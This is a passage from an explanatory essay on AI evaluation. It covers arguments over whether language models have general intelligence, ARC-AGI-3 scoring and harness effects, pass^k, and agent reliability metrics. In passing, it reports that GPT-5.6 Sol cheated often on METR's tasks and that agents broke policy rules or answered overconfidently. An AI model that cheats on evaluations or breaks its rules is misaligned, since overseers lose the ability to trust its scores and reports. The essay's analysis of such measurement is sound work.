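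A high score can also mislead. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task where models had to write seven sentences with a palindromic structure, so that the first matched the last, the second the sixth, and the third the fifth. Claude 4.7 Opus planned its sentences, counted words and revised, but it was one word out in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B copied its first three sentences in reverse order after the fourth and scored 1. The paper credits Claude with comprehension and Llama with a mechanical shortcut. However, Claude's written working is only weak evidence of how it produced its answer, and copying the sentences was arguably the more sensible solution. Neither score is much help in judging which model better understood the structure.

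Anyone can explain away any failure by saying that the model has the ability but didn't show it, so this explanation is credible only if it predicts which change to the test would bring the ability out, and the change then works. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap between identifying mental states and using them, so the models probably had some of the ability all along. But a prompt can also do part of the task for the model. If it tells the model to work out what a character knows before predicting what she will do, the model no longer has to infer that her knowledge matters.

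The models' failures matter even though people fail these tests too. According to the keystone argument, an exam written for people works for a model if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. Similar error rates don't show that it does. People and models might each get 30% of questions wrong while the people's errors follow a few familiar misconceptions and the models' errors don't. Some models that misunderstood the concept would then pass an exam that people who misunderstood it would fail. A study that gave people and models the same tasks would have to compare their mistakes as well as their scores.

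The refund shop needs less than this. If its agent applies the new returns policy only when its instructions include a reminder to check the date, the agent has the ability in some sense. The shop can add the reminder, which is much cheaper than a new model. Without it, the agent will still pay the wrong refunds.

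## Judging claims of general intelligence

A refund agent that copes with reworded claims and a new returns policy has shown that it can handle refunds. The company selling the underlying model may also claim that the model is generally intelligent, so the shop can use it for warranty claims, disputes with suppliers and next year's accounts. People mainly defend such claims either by pointing to how many kinds of task a model already does well or by measuring how efficiently it learns a new task.

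### The argument from what models can already do

In a comment in the journal Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the best language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Their argument has roughly four premises:

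1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have enough breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in each. Clear cases, above all people, set the standard for "enough".
2. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
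3. The best language models do things that we would accept as ample evidence of general intelligence in a person.
4. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than rival explanations such as clever imitation, and nothing that the models lack is essential to it.

They conclude that these models have general intelligence. The fourth premise is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe.

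Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first, the level of the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best models meet the first two, and they don't require the third because few people meet it. They also don't require a system to be free of mistakes, master every field or work the way a brain does.

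People who claim that AI has reached general intelligence answer most objections by saying that critics hold machines to standards they don't apply to people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several examples. One answer is that models don't need bodies to be intelligent, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio. Another is that they don't need to set their own goals, because an oracle that spoke only when asked a question wouldn't either. A third is that people, like models, make things up, since they have false memories and often state them with confidence.

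The last answer is too quick because, as the potemkin researchers argue, the kinds of mistakes matter as well as their number. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story raises another problem with the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues call the objection biased towards human beings, but their own definition uses human abilities as the standard. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for exceptions. They would then have to say which tasks count, and the conclusion depends heavily on that list.

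Critics also say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This standard is sensible, and harder to meet than it may sound. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes would fail it, because they gave nearly perfect directions but could no longer do so once a few roads were closed. A language model might meet the standard for returns policies and fail it for street plans, so evaluators would have to test each subject separately.

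### Whether we can judge people and models alike

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the second premise, arguing that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In his view, this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that it can't fully explain.

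No program could meet that requirement, because a program's mechanism always accounts for what it does, yet Vannacci says he doesn't think artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. The same requirement would mean that people stopped counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Saying that a model predicts the next token also explains very little about why it solved one olympiad problem and failed another, just as saying that a student's neurons fired explains little about the student. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) likewise argue that dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" needs further justification.

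The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection on Daily Nous. An inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including how the behaviour came about. A shopper can normally recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if she knows that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, an exam result can be weaker evidence about a model than about a student, because the model may have trained on the exam, while a student who had no phone probably worked out the answers.

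This is a good reason to reject the second premise as it stands, but it doesn't refute the conclusion. Evaluators can test the rival explanation by setting problems that nobody has published. Maudlin goes further, saying that no output could be enough because a look-up table could in principle produce the same answers, a possibility that Block's argument already covers. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can answer well without being larger than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

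Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean dependable ability across a wide range of environments, including new ones. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term. Chen and colleagues think others, especially in industry, have changed the standard by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which we don't expect from any one person. Both sides have a point, because people make mistakes and are still generally intelligent, but a person whose judgment failed whenever a case was slightly unusual would not be a clear example of general intelligence.

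Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and models rated how reliable news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. This finding is more useful than an objection about mechanisms because it predicts how a model will behave. An AI agent that handles refunds might match the staff on clear claims but be much less likely to ask for help with unclear ones.

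### Whether intelligence is one thing

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, objects to the question of whether models have human-level intelligence. Its author thinks that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a tangle for a single thing. Models may therefore have human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. The post also criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean something close to superintelligence.

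The first premise survives this objection, since a system could have enough breadth and depth without a single underlying quality. The objection weakens the evidence more. We can test a person on a few abilities and guess the rest because we know which abilities usually go together in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, we can infer much less about a model's practical judgment from an olympiad medal than we could about a student's, and we have to test the model's practical judgment directly.

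People's scores on different tests tend to rise together, and so do models' scores. A model that beats other models at mathematics therefore probably beats them at history too, but it may not be as good at history as a person who matches it at mathematics.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Feser objects in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that the definition would be circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because similar performance on tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it. In the same way, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't prove that he has found gold, because pyrite also fits the definition.

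The charge of circularity isn't very serious, because Chen and colleagues can list the tasks they mean. The charge of begging the question succeeds against anyone who expects their argument to persuade a follower of Searle. Chen and colleagues treat intelligence as a functional property, which depends on what a system can do rather than what it is made of, and Feser doesn't accept that.

Feser's own argument has the same weakness. He says we already know that computers only simulate intelligence because, as Searle held, they process symbols without grasping their meaning. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks are not real magic however convincing they look. But everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, and there is no such agreement about whether computation can amount to intelligence. Imitation gold isn't gold, but a correct proof is a proof whatever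 wrote it, and neither side's argument establishes which of these intelligence is more like.

The argument in Nature supports a fairly modest claim, that the best models perform a wide range of difficult tasks that someone has already tried them on. Whether they can do work that nobody has tried them on depends partly on how they learn.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires efficient learning. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but a shop hiring one of them for a job that will keep changing should prefer the faster learner.

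François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. Enough training examples or human engineering can give a machine almost any single skill, so having one skill is weak evidence that it can learn another. Two refund agents might each get 95% of cases right, one after ten million examples and the other after reading the policy and seeing twenty cases. The second is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least if both started with similar knowledge, but their refund scores don't distinguish them by the definition in Nature.

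Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organization he co-founded to run the tests, recounts their history. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching huge numbers of possible programs. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models made rapid progress. A second version in 2025 used rules that took people about five minutes to work out, instead of 30 seconds, and models improved on that too.

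The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. It may still have reasoned its way to the answers, but its score no longer reliably measured how well it learned something unfamiliar.

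### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan a way to reach the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

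The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld 110. Half of the withheld games are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practising on the public games helps less.

It also hired members of the public to play, ten for each game. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two of the ten completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all.

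A level's score depends on how many actions the player took. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system took a, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third, so a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

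Counting actions penalizes a system that tries everything until something works. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the same foundation, treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. This is only partly right, because the count includes experience gained during the game but leaves out the model's earlier training and the computing power it uses between moves. A model trained on thousands of similar games could need very few actions without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

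### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it keep the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

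| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That result comes from a different run than the 62.7% score, though people may easily assume both came from the same one.

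The scores depend on efficiency as well as completion, so they aren't percentages of games solved. A system could get 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, since $(1/1.26)^2 \approx 0.63$, or by playing very efficiently but failing some later levels. Because scores are capped, a score of 99.9% doesn't show how far a system exceeds the baseline.

Astra learned the games well from little experience. It kept compact notes on where objects were, how they affected each other and what moves it planned. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules. These results count against the view that language models can't work out for themselves what a new task requires, at least when the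 task is a small game.

People still cost much less. The most accurate run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests comparing people and machines that use the same energy and space, since otherwise, in the reader's analogy, we are comparing a bird with a projectile from a huge cannon. Chen and colleagues would say that cost is irrelevant to intelligence. If intelligence is efficiency, however, somebody has to choose which resources to count. A system that uses few actions but a lot of money may look efficient or wasteful depending on that choice.

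### What the harness changes

OpenAI had already found that the harness could make a model score below its ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

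OpenAI changed both features. It kept the model's private reasoning and had the model summarize the record when it became too long, a process called compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games, which is further evidence that "humans can solve 100%" is a poor guide to how a typical person performs. The model's official score of 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games, so it isn't comparable with the 38.3%.

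The foundation has good reasons to keep a standard harness. If every company supplied its own, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better engineering. Engineers can also build their own understanding of a game into the harness. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that harnesses built for particular games don't measure progress towards general intelligence.

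OpenAI's settings, by contrast, help the model remember and contain no advice about the games. OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and other developers can switch them on. People taking the test remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it learns. The foundation predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in commercial services, and these settings seem to be an example.

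The headline of TNW's launch report, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Under the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW rightly criticizes reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because that comparison changes both the model and the harness. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. So both the model and the harness can make a large difference, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributed.

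Which test is fair depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, though it may favour models that write good notes. The Provider Adapter is fairer for judging what Astra can learn, since it removes a handicap without supplying answers. The foundation now publishes both scores. A buyer should look for results from the software it will use, since the refund shop would gain nothing from the memory behind the 99.9% score if its own system discarded the reasoning after every message.

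### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

The foundation defines AGI as a system's ability to acquire any skill a person can, and to do so as efficiently. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it maintained that position after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Most skills that people learn are less clearly defined. A refund clerk, for example, deals with contradictory policies and customers who lie, and she gets no clear signal when she has succeeded.

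If a generally intelligent system would do well at these games, doing badly is evidence against general intelligence, but doing well doesn't show how the system would learn everything else. The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between people and AI, and it replaces a test that no longer shows one. This may look like moving the goalposts, especially as the foundation says it is already exploring what the next generation of benchmarks should measure. But its approach would eventually support a claim of general intelligence if its designers kept looking and could no longer find tasks that people learn easily and machines don't. The approach would be more convincing if the foundation said in advance how long or how widely it would have to look.

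An outsider also can't tell from the score whether a developer trained its model on many games made to resemble these. If it did, the result would still be impressive engineering, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model would learn an unfamiliar job.

### A profile of human abilities

Some researchers would replace a single test with a profile of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also recommends, to divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, and they adapt tests designed for people to measure them. They found that the models of the time had very uneven profiles and were especially weak at storing new long-term memories.

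A profile of scores on separate abilities handles the objection that intelligence is a mix of many things better than a yes-or-no verdict does. Someone who disputes the word "intelligence" can still learn that a model reasons well and remembers badly. But this advantage disappears if people quote only the average. With ten equally weighted abilities, a model with full marks on nine and zero on storing memories would score 90%, although an employee who couldn't store memories would have to relearn the job every day.

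The theory behind the profile also describes people rather than models. A reading comprehension test that fairly represents what a person can do with a text might not do so for a model. Each part of the profile therefore needs its own evidence of construct validity.

Critics classify the proposal differently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite it with approval for requiring dependable performance beyond selected benchmarks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, list it among attempts to represent intelligence with a fixed set of tasks, and consider such attempts a mistake. The two descriptions are compatible because a definition can require dependable ability in general while its tests cover only a fixed sample of tasks.

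### Whether intelligence tests predict other performance

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence, partly because scores on intelligence benchmarks are a poor guide to how useful a model is. They support this with two charts. The first compares models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that does better on the ARC puzzles doesn't always get a better rating. The second shows results on benchmarks for answering science questions, extracting names and other details from text, and answering recent programming questions. Models that did well on one of these benchmarks didn't always do well on the others.

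This evidence is thin. The paper reports "limited correlation" but gives no correlation coefficient, confidence interval or count of the models. A few models ranking differently on two charts could reflect a weak relationship or just noise. A preference vote is also an odd standard for a test of learning, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. If most of the models did very badly on the harder puzzles, those scores could hardly have predicted anything.

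Other results are mixed. Benchmarks in general do predict each other, though partly because, as Kearns argues, larger models do better at most things. Astra is one case that supports Dhar and colleagues. TNW reports that, despite an eightfold improvement on ARC-AGI-3, Astra first scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor. The firm Artificial Analysis, which runs this combination of benchmarks, then replaced that version with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets, so the tie is evidence only about the older mix of tasks.

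Dhar and colleagues would measure generality instead, which they define as a model's average performance over a whole range of tasks. If Q says how likely each task t is to come up, and $f_M(t)$ is model M's performance on it, then

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)].$$

The definition doesn't mention intelligence or assume that one hidden quality produces the performance. But someone has to choose Q, and that choice brings back much of the old disagreement. The same systems would rank very differently on a list dominated by programming than on one dominated by childcare.

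They also claim that testing n tasks with m items each makes the error shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. This is too optimistic for their own definition. It treats 10 tasks with 1,000 items each as equivalent to 10,000 separate tasks. Their derivation includes a second source of error, from the choice of tasks, which shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, but the final formula leaves it out. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of a model's performance between tasks and $\sigma_w$ is the typical variation within one, the standard error is about

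$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}.$$

If performance varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average score on ten tasks with 1,000 items each has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Nearly all of that error comes from testing only ten tasks. The shorter formula, which ignores variation between tasks, gives half a point at most.

The shop can use this to check the vendor's claim that the model will handle all its other office work. If the shop has time to mark 500 cases and the variation between tasks is the same, 100 cases from each of five kinds of work would give a standard error of up to about 9 points, while 25 cases from each of 20 kinds would give about 5. The shop should choose the kinds at random from its own records, because a vendor would probably pick the ones its model does best.

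## Measuring whether the system succeeds every time

Testing many kinds of work gives the shop a better estimate of the agent's average accuracy, but the average doesn't show whether the agent will succeed every time on a given request, which the shop needs to know before handing over the work. Suppose two agents each get 90% of refund requests right. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every request. The steady agent always gets the same 90% of requests right and always gets the other 10% wrong.

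Giving each agent the same request eight times distinguishes them. The erratic agent succeeds on all eight attempts with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The steady agent always does so on nine requests in ten and never on the other, so its average probability is 0.90. This measure, called pass^k, is the probability that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

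A higher pass^k doesn't mean fewer mistakes. If eight different customers write in, the chance that all of them get the right outcome is 43% with either agent. What differs is where the mistakes fall. If the steady agent's failures are all gifts that the recipient wants to return, the shop can send gift returns to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent might fail on any request, so the staff must either check everything or accept that one decision in ten is wrong. (The division of work also requires that the shop can recognize the difficult requests in advance. A steady agent whose failures have nothing obvious in common is not much easier to manage than an erratic one.)

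The erratic agent is better for jobs where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests, because a user can let the agent try until something works. The measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, it is practically 100% for the erratic agent and still 90% for the steady one. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, as when a shop has already paid a refund to a thief.

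The shop's own agent got 475 of 500 requests right in one attempt each. Running every request three times would show whether it always fails the same 25 requests or fails any request one time in twenty. In the second case, about 71 of the 500 requests would succeed on some attempts and fail on others, compared with none in the first.

### How pass^k works in practice

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark close to the shop's situation. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, and the agent must follow a written policy while looking up and changing records in a database. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the database ends up in the single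 correct state and the agent's replies include both amounts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this check after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, their estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs are successful, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average.

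GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%, if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure was between these, so there were some tasks the model could nearly always do and many that it sometimes failed.

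*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule. Suppose repeated attempts share some hidden condition that affects their chance of success, p. Then

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^k,$$

and a large gap between the two sides is a warning that the attempts aren't independent. The hidden condition may be the difficulty of the task, but it may also be a slow server that afternoon. An evaluator who makes all eight attempts within an hour could mistake the day's conditions for a property of the agent, so it is safer to spread them out.

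The notation also leads to errors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8", which is impossible, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts can't be lower than the chance of success in one. A more common problem is that papers report only the success rate for one attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many do this, too often from a single run of the benchmark.

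### Errors over many steps

An agent can also fail to repeat its success because a task has many steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a six-step refund succeeds 94% of the time, a 50-step task 61%, and a 100-step task 37%. To reach 90% on the 50-step task, the agent could make only about one mistake in 475 steps.

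This calculation gives too low a success rate if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, its success rate on 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. The calculated rate is also too low if the mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. The average is still 99% per step, but 68% of the 50-step tasks succeed, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds the simple product.

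The calculation is too optimistic if one mistake makes others more likely. An agent that opens the wrong customer's order will then check the wrong dates and refund the wrong card. Testing each step separately from a correct starting point won't reveal this. τ-bench doesn't show how much task length matters, because its tasks take only minutes. *Beyond pass@1* therefore sets out to measure pass^k separately for tasks of different lengths.

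The same issue affects METR's time horizons. Besides the 50% horizon, METR publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter because models do worse on longer tasks. Under the simplifying assumption that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Its 80% horizon is then about 0.32h, and its 99% horizon about 0.0145h.

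For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual estimate of h was 11.3 hours, though METR doesn't consider it robust because the model cheated so often. Under this simple model, Sol would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.6 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. These two task lengths are illustrations, not measurements. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the 80% horizon will be shorter. A horizon also doesn't measure how consistently a model succeeds on the same task. At its 50% horizon, a model might complete half of the tasks every time and never complete the rest, or it might complete each task half of the time.

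### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have long treated reliability as more than average performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on standards from these fields to divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics. Consistency means behaving the same way each time under the same conditions, and robustness means holding up when conditions change slightly. Predictability means the agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety, which they define narrowly, means the agent rarely breaks its rules and does little harm when it does.

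The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require web searches and files. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. Results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences and how busy the servers were.

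For consistency, the main metric looks at whether repeated attempts end the same way. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's score is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks. Consider a customer's request that the agent approves correctly in three attempts out of five. Its score is $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. Four out of five would score 0.36, and either five or none would score 1. The formula follows from the variance of a result that is either right or wrong, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is never more than ¼. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. With enough attempts, the erratic agent from the beginning of this section would score 0.64 and the steady one 1.

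This is the formula in the final version, published at the ICML conference, where Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for finding a mistake in the earlier calculation. That calculation appears to have given a score of zero to every task with mixed results, which would explain why an older results page, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14/26. A task with three successes in five attempts would then get the same score as one with four. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% before the correction, so that range isn't comparable with newer figures.

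To measure robustness to wording, GPT-4o rewrote each task's instructions five times in the way real users might type them, with abbreviations, typos and asides. The score is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

the accuracy on the rewritten instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. An agent that gets 20% right with either wording scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent is any good.

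Another robustness test made some of the agent's tools fail, and most models lost little or no accuracy. In the published pseudocode, however, the test software hides most of these failures from the agent, which weakens the evidence for robustness. It interferes with 20% of tool calls but then retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls.

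For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They used the Brier score, which compares each confidence $c_i$, written as a fraction, with the result $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure):

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

An agent that gives its confidence as 90% on a task gets a Brier score of 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. With well-chosen confidence scores, a shop could send staff the cases the agent was unsure about, even if its failures had no visible pattern. But the Brier score also rises when an agent becomes more accurate. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and a Brier score of 0.844. An agent with the same accuracy that gave its confidence as 79.5% every time would score 0.837, even though its confidence scores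 wouldn't identify any doubtful cases.

For safety, GPT-4o read each record of what the agent did and checked it against rules such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the right amount. The score is

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its attempts with an average severity of 0.6, so it scored about 0.96. That average is above medium, which sits awkwardly with the paper's remark that most violations were of low to moderate severity.

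Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score has the same problem. An agent that commits one serious violation in 100 attempts scores 0.99, the same as one that commits four minor violations. A shop would want to see the violations themselves. Also, 26 tasks are far too few to rule out rare failures.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

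Over the two years of model releases, accuracy improved a great deal, but the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency also depends on the benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where it can search the web in many different ways.

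Some dimensions lagged more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They did much less well at identifying which tasks they had failed, and on GAIA some of the most recent models were worse at this than their predecessors. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

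The consistency result needs careful reading because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton's page for GPT-5.5 can be compared with its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Their figures fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five described in the paper. For instance, an accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three attempts, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so the number of such tasks can be calculated.

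| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (calculated) | Tasks solved every time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

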